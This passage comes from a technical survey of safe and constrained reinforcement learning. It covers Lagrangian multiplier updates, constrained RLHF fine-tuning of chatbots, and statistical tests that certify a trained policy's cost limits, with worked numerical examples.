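*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) aims to remove the need for tuning by using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from industrial engineering. ADRC uses an observer to continually estimate everything that pushes the system off course, and adjusts the control to cancel it. Here these disturbances include the agent's own learning, which changes how the cost responds to λ. The paper compares an ADRC version of PPO-Lagrangian with the standard and PID versions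 over five seeds, and argues that the ADRC version stays stable without retuning for each environment. The method's developers ran this comparison, so tests by other groups on tasks with several constraints would be more informative.

### Telling the causes of failure apart

An agent can exceed its cost limit because the training algorithm failed to find a good policy or estimated the cost incorrectly, or because the stated problem did not express what the designer wanted. These causes need different remedies, and a learning curve alone rarely shows which cause is responsible.

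In SafeOR-Gym's two plant-scheduling problems, an exact solver can find plans that satisfy every constraint, yet none of the eight algorithms got its violation cost below 71. Because such plans exist, these are optimisation failures. Ramanujam and colleagues explain that a small change in an action can start a different task or make a later one impossible. The reward and cost then jump instead of changing smoothly, so gradients give little guidance, and a better multiplier update would not solve this.

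Estimation failures arise when the agent acts on wrong predictions of cost. One method in GUARD, the safety layer, replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that a linear model predicts to be safe. It reduced the cost from 1.7 to 0.2 on the drone but raised it from 8.0 to 46.0 on the ant, whose movements are far from linear.

Errors in predicted cost do more harm when the predictions are also used to update the Lagrange multiplier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that bias in its safety critic prevented the agent from learning safe policies. Standard corrections did not help, so the method updates the multiplier with the real cost of each training episode instead. The PID variant in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* adds an estimate based on intrinsic cost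 to the measured cost and passes the sum to the controller.

GUARD sets the cost limit to 0, which can itself cause a method to fail. One of the methods it tests, TRPO-IPO, uses a logarithmic barrier that is defined only when the cost is below the limit, and non-negative costs are never below 0. On the ant, TRPO-IPO earned a reward of 2.6, compared with 59.4 for TRPO, and still had a cost of 6.3. This result is weak evidence about barrier methods on problems where the agent can start with a cost below the limit.

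These benchmarks are all simulations in which violations harm nobody, so researchers can tune each method over many unsafe runs. Spoor and colleagues' search over fixed multipliers took about a thousand runs. An engineer training on real equipment would have far fewer trials to choose the settings, so sensitivity to tuning is also a safety problem.

### What an average cost leaves out

Even a perfectly trained agent can behave dangerously if its limit applies only to the expected cost. Suppose the limit is 25. One policy has a cost of 25 in every episode, while another has no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of 500 in the rest. Both average 25, so both meet the limit. The 90% quantile, the level that 90% of episodes stay within, is 25 for the first policy and 0 for the second, which makes the second look safer. The 99% quantile is 25 for the first and 500 for the second, which shows the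 second policy's rare but high costs.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, require the limit to hold in every episode, with probability one. Their method treats the limit as a budget and adds the remaining budget z to what the agent observes. It starts at z = b, and after each step

z ← (z − c(s,a)) / γ.

Dividing by γ accounts for discounting, since later costs count for less and the same budget covers more of them. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 10 grows to about 27 after 100 steps without cost. The agent receives its usual reward while z is at least 0, and a large penalty −n at every step once z is negative.

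An agent that observes its remaining cost budget can take risks until the budget runs low. Suppose an episode consists of ten undiscounted decisions between a safe action, which earns and costs nothing, and a risky action, which earns 1 and costs 1. The limit on total cost is 2.5. The best policy that cannot observe past costs chooses the risky action with probability 1/4 at each decision. It earns 2.5 on average and meets the limit in expectation, but 47% of its episodes exceed 2.5. A policy that tracks its past costs can choose the risky action twice and then stop. It earns 2, a fifth less, and never exceeds the limit.

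The change affects only the environment, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent without a multiplier. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also enlarged the state, but they added the multiplier. Sootla and colleagues argue that the remaining budget, z, measures risk within an episode more directly. Since the limit is the starting value of z, one policy can also learn to handle a range of limits.

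Their main theorem requires bounded rewards, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transitions that change smoothly with the state and action. For any finite penalty, the problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process with an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the remaining budget. As the penalty grows, the best attainable values converge to those of the problem with an infinite penalty.

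The guarantee of safety in every episode holds for an infinite penalty, but a real agent trains with a finite one. If an action adds 1 to the reward but has a 0.1% chance of exhausting the budget, the agent will still take it unless the total penalty exceeds 1,000. Very large penalties, however, produce rare and extreme values that are hard for a critic to learn.

In some environments, no policy can guarantee staying within the budget. If a gust of wind can push a drone over its budget whatever the agent does, every policy has an infinitely bad expected value, and the objective no longer distinguishes a careful policy from a reckless one. The designer then has to choose an acceptable probability of exceeding the budget, as in the probability constraint that Tangri and Calliess use for Canary.

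## Constrained fine-tuning of language models

Developers also use primal-dual methods to fine-tune chatbots under a limit on harmful replies. The language model is the policy, the user's prompt x is the state, and the whole reply y is the action. Each episode has only one decision, so no discounting is needed, and the reply probabilities replace the occupancy measure. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness or harm, so both the reward and the cost have to be learned from human judgments.

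Chatbots are usually fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to score well on that model. Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry rule, under which a reply that scores 1 point higher than another is preferred about 73% of the time.

### Safe RLHF

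Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, combined this procedure with constrained reinforcement learning. Annotators ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled each reply safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a cost model on both the harm rankings and the safety labels. The labels give its scores a zero point, so a positive cost means the model classifies the reply as harmful.

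Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most 0 for every reply to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this, they limited the average cost instead, which lets the negative costs of harmless replies offset the positive costs of harmful ones.

The training method was PPO-Lagrangian, according to *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to models that also process images, gives a multiplier update of the form

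ln λ ← ln λ + ηλ (average cost − b).

This keeps λ positive, but a small multiplier changes very slowly. With η = 0.1 and an excess cost of 1, λ rises from 1 to 1.105, but if it starts at 0.01, it rises only to 0.01001. A chatbot that has been safe for a long time may therefore face almost no penalty when it starts to violate the limit.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, in three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of replies that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. Each round also brought new human judgments, and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, so the constraint may not be the only cause of these improvements.

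None of the seven fixed cost weights tested, from 0.01 to 100, improved both helpfulness and harmlessness as much as the adaptive multiplier did.

### A closed form for every multiplier

Fine-tuning usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, the chatbot before reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the Safe RLHF problem with this penalty:

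maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)  subject to  E[c(x,y)] ≤ b.

The KL divergence is averaged over prompts, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. For a fixed λ, one policy maximises the Lagrangian:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − λc(x,y))/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the Lagrangian L. For any policy π,

D(λ) − L(π,λ) = β KL(π‖π_λ).

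The right side is zero only when π = π_λ, so the maximiser is unique. The penalty therefore breaks ties between policies as the entropy bonus did, and the two are equivalent when the reference model is uniform.

The dual function also has an explicit formula:

D(λ) = λb + β E_x[ ln E_{y∼π_ref} exp((r(x,y) − λc(x,y))/β) ].

The function's curvature is the variance of the cost under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β, so the function is smooth and convex. The formula uses only replies from the reference model, so a developer can estimate λ* before training anything.

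In theory, then, a fixed weight of λ* should work as well as an adaptive multiplier. Dai and colleagues may have found an advantage for the adaptive multiplier because they tested only a coarse grid of fixed weights, or because of the order in which the chatbot learns. Spoor and colleagues gave the second explanation for a similar result in control tasks.

### Finding the multiplier before training

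Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, turned this formula into a method with two stages:

1. Sample replies from the reference model, score them with the reward and cost models, and find the λ that minimises the estimated D.
2. Fine-tune the chatbot once, with r − λc as its reward.

The first stage is a convex problem with one variable per constraint. Assuming that some policy is strictly feasible and that no combination of the constraints is constant across the replies to each prompt, Huang and colleagues prove that the optimal multiplier is unique and that gradient descent finds it quickly. (They bound the curvature of D by G/β, where G is the largest safety score. A variance can be as large as G², so the bound should be G²/β, which calls for smaller steps.)

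The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, a form of supervised learning, instead of reinforcement learning. It samples pairs of replies, picks a winner in each pair using r − λc and the Bradley–Terry rule, and trains the chatbot on these artificial preferences. Fine-tuning one model took about 15 hours on a single graphics processor.

Huang and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and used the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. They estimated λ from 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. The estimate stabilized after about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 replies per prompt, especially for strict limits. Under a strict limit, π_λ depends on the safest replies the reference model can produce, and a small sample contains few of them.

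They tested eight limits, from 1.4 above the reference model's average cost to 5.4 below it. On held-out prompts, the change in average cost was close to the predicted change, and they describe the constraints as nearly satisfied. This is good evidence that the multiplier calculation carries over to a trained network. But the cost model used in training also scored the replies, so the test could not reveal harm that this model misses. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4, higher multipliers again made the chatbot safer and less helpful.

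### Guarantees for the trained network

The closed form describes an ideal distribution over replies, but a neural network may be unable to represent it, so the multiplier calculated in advance may be wrong for the network. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) addresses this by alternating between training the network for the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier based on the network's measured cost.

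Its error terms depend on a parametrisation gap, ε_par, which measures how far the network class is from representing the ideal policies. The duality gap is of order ε_par, and the errors in the final policy's reward and cost are of order √ε_par. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries, also bounds the duality gap by the parametrisation gap.

The identity D(λ) − L(π,λ) = β KL(π‖π_λ) suggests where the square root comes from. If the network's Lagrangian value is 0.001 below the maximum and β = 0.1, its KL divergence from the ideal policy is 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, its probability of giving a harmful reply can then differ from the ideal policy's by up to 7 percentage points. With β = 0.01, the bound rises to 22 points. A policy with a near-optimal Lagrangian value can therefore still violate the constraint substantially, especially when the KL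 penalty is weak.

The 2025 paper also has a best-iterate guarantee, meaning that at least one policy produced during training is good, but the developer still has to find out which one. Each round requires nearly maximising the Lagrangian, which is non-concave in the network's weights.

In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) prove a guarantee for the final policy of OPD, a method without such inner loops. OPD applies the optimistic updates described earlier to both the policy and the multiplier. If the policy can be any distribution over replies, the bound on the distance from the optimal policy and multiplier shrinks by a constant factor per update.

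The theorem assumes that some policy is strictly feasible, that scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every possible reply a probability of at least some p_min > 0. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ replies of 100 tokens, so p_min can be at most about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰.

For neural networks, a further error term remains, which depends on p_min and on the sampling and numerical error in each natural-gradient step. An exact natural-gradient step equals the ideal update for a tabular softmax policy, but generally not for a neural network, and none of the stated assumptions bounds the difference. The result therefore supports a guarantee for networks only if their natural-gradient steps are close to the ideal updates.

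Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit of OPD on the two-action problem, with a limit of 0.3, β = 0.05 and a reference policy that takes the risky action 30% of the time. With step sizes of 0.6, OPD converges and the standard primal-dual method does not. But the KL penalty also damps the standard method, which would converge if the multiplier's step size were below about 0.24, according to a linear approximation near the solution.

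The test on Alpaca-7B also used deliberately large step sizes. OPD met the safety limit, while the standard method ended with worse safety scores. This shows that OPD tolerates poor settings better, but not that a well-tuned standard method would fail. The tested version used ordinary PPO updates for the chatbot and made only the multiplier update optimistic.

### What the constraint measures

All these theorems bound the average score a learned cost model gives to replies, over a fixed distribution of prompts. In Safe RLHF, the cost models used for training correctly classified 85% to 96% of test replies as safe or unsafe and correctly ranked about 75% of pairs by harm. The annotators agreed on only 67% of the safety comparisons.

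Huang and colleagues prove that errors in the cost model add at most order ε_c to the constraint violation, where ε_c is the model's typical error in comparing two replies from the reference model. The constant in this bound can be large, because fine-tuning makes some rare replies common. Suppose one reply in 10,000 from the reference model is harmful, with a true cost of 1, but the cost model scores it as 0. The other replies are harmless and earn 1 less reward. With β = 0.1, the closed form multiplies the harmful reply's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the optimal policy gives that reply 69% of the time. The true average cost is then 0.69, even though ε_c is only 0.014.

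The theorem also assumes that the truly optimal policy's cost, as estimated by the learned model, is within the limit. If its true cost is exactly at the limit, even a slight overestimate violates this assumption.

Reward models have the same weakness. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that training against a fixed reward model nearly always raises the score that model assigns, but true quality improves only for a while and then often declines. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 experiments that larger reward models and more training data reduced this overoptimisation.

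In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed using a constraint to prevent overoptimisation. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the developer first finds the proxy point, the reward-model score beyond which further gains no longer improve true quality. Training then keeps the chatbot close to the reference model while requiring it to reach that score, so there is no incentive to go far beyond it. The 2025 paper used the method as a baseline and located the proxy point with a "gold" model that stood in for human judgment. A developer without such a model has to collect human judgments, and the proxy point may change with a new reward model or different prompts.

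*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) instead avoids learned reward and cost models, for tabular policies and conversations of any length. Evaluators compare pairs of conversations and also judge whether single conversations are acceptably harmless. The algorithm converts the frequencies of these answers into differences in reward and cost, which it uses to update the policy and multiplier as in NPG-PD. It is guaranteed to converge globally at polynomial rates.

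This method requires a known formula linking the evaluators' answers to the true reward and cost, and the conversion is very sensitive when one answer is almost certain. With the Bradley–Terry rule and γ = 0.99, the theory's constant for this sensitivity must exceed 10²⁷. Replacing the learned cost model with human judgment may therefore require an impractical number of comparisons to guarantee the result.

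A change in the mix of prompts can push the average cost over the limit even if the cost model is perfect. Suppose a chatbot's average cost is −5 on ordinary prompts and +20 on prompts designed to provoke harm. If these harmful prompts make up 10% of the total, the overall average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0. If their share rises to 30%, the average is +2.5, which exceeds the limit even though the chatbot has not changed.

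## Testing a finished policy for constraint satisfaction

A developer can get a guarantee for a deep network without a theorem about its training. Once training stops, the policy is fixed, so the costs of new episodes are independent draws from one distribution. The developer can then use standard statistics to compute an upper confidence bound on the expected cost C(π), and accept the policy only if this bound is within the limit b.

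### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose an episode's cost is always between 0 and 100, and let q be the largest acceptable chance of accepting an unsafe policy. After K test episodes, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

C(π) ≤ measured mean + 100 √( ln(1/q) / (2K) ),

which holds with probability at least 1 − q. If the limit is 25 and the measured mean is 20, the last term can be at most 5. For 95% confidence, q is 0.05 and ln(1/q) is about 3, so the test needs 10,000 × 3 / (2 × 5²) = 600 episodes. If the measured mean were 24, it would need 15,000.

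A policy whose true expected cost is 20 passes the 600-episode test only about half the time, because its measured mean is often slightly above 20. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, the test needs about 1,000 episodes for this policy to pass nine times out of ten.

Ruling out rarer failures takes far more testing. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in K episodes is (1−p)^K, which drops to 5% when K is about 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure, or about 208 days of continuous running at ten minutes per episode. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 episodes. Looser targets need far fewer episodes. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *CORE-RL* that 45 episodes without failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90%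 confidence.

The confidence level limits how often an unsafe policy passes the test, but it doesn't give the share of passing policies that are safe. If a developer tests 100 unsafe policies at 95% confidence, up to five pass on average, and every policy that passes is unsafe. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) reports this effect in a related test, which checks whether a selection of training data contains few enough unsafe episodes. For a simulated ant robot, the selection passed in 25 of 6,000 repetitions, and in all 25 it contained too many unsafe episodes.

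Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible costs. With a standard deviation of 30, Student's t-test would need about 100 episodes instead of 600, but it assumes that the measured mean is roughly normally distributed. Suppose a policy has a cost of 24 in 98% of episodes and 100 in the rest, so its expected cost is 25.5. In 13% of tests with 100 episodes, every measured cost is 24 and the unsafe policy passes, which is well above the intended maximum of 5%.

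### The Seldonian scheme

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, made such a test part of the learning algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if its chance of returning an unsafe solution is at most q. Their version works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to select a candidate policy that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
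3. Use the other part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour. Return the candidate if the bound is acceptable, and otherwise return "no solution found".

The guarantee holds because the algorithm can return an unsafe policy only if the upper bound is below the true value, which happens with probability at most q. The candidate does not depend on the test data, so the proof applies to any selection method, including PPO-Lagrangian with a deep network. If the test relies on an approximation, as the t-test does, Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm quasi-Seldonian.

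Candidate selection has to allow for the test's margin. In the example above, a policy trained to a cost of exactly 25 would almost never pass, so the developer should train with a lower cost limit.

The algorithm needs the option to refuse because there may be too little data to show that any policy is safe. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) suggests falling back on the existing solution in that case. It also notes that an algorithm that always refuses is Seldonian, so a low rate of unsafe results is hard to interpret without the rate of refusals.

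Thomas and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated insulin calculator, which decides how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. The new policy was not allowed to increase the prevalence of low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that increased it, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. An ordinary algorithm often returned harmful policies, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

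### Improving on a baseline with logged data

Sometimes the developer has only records of an existing policy, the baseline, and cannot run a new one to test it. Safe policy improvement aims to produce a policy whose return is, with high probability, at worst slightly below the baseline's. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced a method for this, SPIBB, which gets its guarantee by restricting training rather than by testing the finished policy.

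SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state. If a pair appears fewer than k times, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It distributes the remaining probability among the better-known actions to maximise the return in a model estimated from the data. With probability at least 1 − q, the new policy's return falls short of the baseline's by at most

(4V/(1−γ)) √(2L/k) − predicted improvement,

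where V is the largest possible return and L is ln(2N/q) plus ln 2 for each state, with N state-action pairs.

This bound is informative only when the threshold k is very large. With 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1 and q = 0.05, the first term falls to 0.1 only when k is about 33 million. At that threshold, SPIBB would copy the baseline everywhere if the dataset had fewer than 33 million samples. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used k = 10 in its experiments, which makes the first term 181 in this example, where no return can exceed 1. The theorem therefore does not guarantee good results at k = 10, and any that occur are empirical evidence about the method.

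Laroche and colleagues also found that a variant without the guarantee was even safer in their experiments. The variant can reduce the probability of a rarely tried action that looks bad, whereas the proved version has to keep the baseline's probability for that action. Their deep-network version, SPIBB-DQN, replaces the counts with estimates called pseudo-counts, which the finite-state theorem does not cover. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) develops a theory that guarantees improvement for agents that learn a world model while they act, if each update stays close enough to the current policy.

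A developer with a cost limit needs a bound on cost as well as a guarantee on return. Thomas and colleagues object that methods which guarantee return alone treat lower return as the only undesirable behaviour, and so offer no protection when higher return comes with more harm.

### What breaks the guarantee

Testing many policies and keeping one that passes raises the chance of accepting an unsafe one. If a developer tests 20 slightly unsafe policies independently, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides q by the number of policies, which here raises the requirement from 600 to 1,200 episodes per policy. The developer must count every attempt, and a policy retrained in response to the test results needs fresh test data.

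Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing q. The developer ranks the policies before seeing the test data, tests them in that order, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe policy can then pass only if the first unsafe one in the ranking passes, which has probability at most q. When Haroon and Fleming tested 12 candidate selections of training data, fixed-sequence testing certified a selection for one navigation task in 65% of repetitions, compared with 30% for Bonferroni.

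When episodes are correlated, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of episodes. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a continuous run. Suppose 600 episodes come from 20 sessions, and all the episodes in a session have nearly the same cost. The developer can treat each session's average as one observation, but the Hoeffding margin then grows from 5 to 27. In a simulator, resetting everything at random before each episode avoids the problem.

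Running more simulated episodes cannot correct for a simulator that differs from the real setting. GS and colleagues accepted a policy for a simulated navigation task after observing failures in 2.9% of episodes. When they added moderate noise to the policy's observations, it failed in 38.9%. Testing under a range of disturbances helps if the range includes the real conditions. If the probability of any set of possible episodes differs by at most v between the simulator and the real setting, a margin of 100v covers the difference in expected cost. In the example, a v of 0.05 would use up the whole margin of 5. The developer usually does not know v without data from the real setting.

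With logged data, a developer can estimate a new policy's cost by importance sampling, which weights each recorded episode by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under the logged one. Suppose the logged policy took certain actions half the time and the new policy takes them 90% of the time. Each such action multiplies the weight by 1.8, so ten of them give a weight of 357. A bound from Hoeffding's inequality would then require about 76 million episodes instead of 600. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data required for this approach grows exponentially with task length.

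Capping the weights reduces the variance but lowers the estimated cost, which can make an unsafe policy appear to satisfy the constraint. The developer can instead apply the weights to 100 minus the episode's cost. Capping then underestimates this difference and therefore overestimates the cost.

Further training also ends the guarantee, because the test applies only to the policy that produced the data. Even an update that changes action probabilities by at most 0.01 percentage points per state can raise the expected cost by up to 10 over 1,000 steps. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) carries a guarantee over to an updated policy by widening the safety margin in proportion to the size of the update. This requires a known limit on how strongly the environment can react to a change in the policy, so a developer without one has to test again.

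### Tests of deep policies in 2025 and 2026

Haroon and Fleming trained neural networks to imitate selected logged episodes on 15 control tasks, with five random seeds per task, then ran each fixed policy for 2,000 new episodes. An episode's cost could be as high as 1,000, so at their 90% confidence level Hoeffding's margin would have been 24, and no task would have passed. They instead used an empirical Bernstein bound, which accounts for the measured variance but is still valid for any distribution. The average cost was within the limit on 12 tasks, and all five policies passed the test on 10. The table gives five of the tasks, with the average cost over the seeds and the upper bound for the worst seed.

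| Task | Limit | Average cost | Upper bound, worst seed | All seeds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 20 | 1.5 | 5.8 | yes |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 18.5 | 24.0 | yes |
| CarButton2 | 25 | 18.4 | 26.1 | no |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 21.0 | 65.8 | no |
| Swimmer | 20 | 59.7 | 221.3 | no |

On the ten tasks that passed, the worst-seed bound was about 4 to 10 above the average cost. On CarButton2, every seed's measured cost was within the limit, so the test rejected the task because the bound is conservative. Each trained network needs its own test because costs can differ widely between seeds. On PointCircle1, three seeds had costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two had costs of 27.6 and 59.1.

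GS and colleagues tested 12 deep policies from Safety-Gymnasium, one for each combination of four algorithms and three tasks, with 10,000 episodes per setting. A policy failed an episode if it did not complete the task or if its cost exceeded 100. They accepted a policy if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%, at 90% confidence after a Bonferroni correction. Without added noise, only two policies passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. A third policy failed 4.6% of its episodes, but its upper bound was 5.1%.

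The bounds on average cost were looser than those on failure rates. Even with 10,000 episodes, the upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality was 15 above the sample mean. Both accepted policies had average costs of about 29, above their training limit of 25, but passed because the test allowed up to 100 per episode.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the Seldonian scheme to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. During training, they add a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its mean, which makes the model more likely to pass the later t-test. In 30 trials with a small model and q = 0.1, every candidate passed and none was unsafe. This is weak evidence about the test, because a test that accepted everything would have had the same result. Zero failures in 30 trials is also barely enough to support a failure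 rate below 10% at 95% confidence.

In another experiment, 4,000 samples were reserved for the safety test and five cost limits were tried, with one run for each. The method met all five limits, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. With 4,000 samples, the t-test adds about 2% of a standard deviation to the mean, so the test reduces helpfulness only slightly. But like Safe RLHF, the method relies on a learned cost model and on the mix of prompts staying the same.

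Conformal methods instead give a guarantee based on ranks. If a developer runs 99 independent episodes, the next one is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the cost ranking, so with at least 90% probability its cost is no higher than the 90th lowest of the 99. This probability is an average over possible sets of test episodes, so the threshold from a particular set may hold with a lower probability. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses such a threshold to decide when a backup controller should take over from a robot policy that is likely to spill a bottle. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) combines conformal error margins for a learned environment model with a calculation of which states the agent could reach.

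In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues use data from a known safe policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. They cap the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the safe policy's, then raise the cap until a cautious estimate of the risk reaches the limit. Their guarantee accounts for how the cap is chosen, so it avoids the bias of picking the candidate that looks best. It ensures that the average risk is at most the limit plus a term that grows with how much a single data point can change the cap.

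In a test of designing artificial sequences that mimic biological molecules, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals became infeasible. The cap controlled this rate, and moderate limits slightly improved the designs because the agent wasted fewer trials. However, the theorem assumes exact weights for the past data, which require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.
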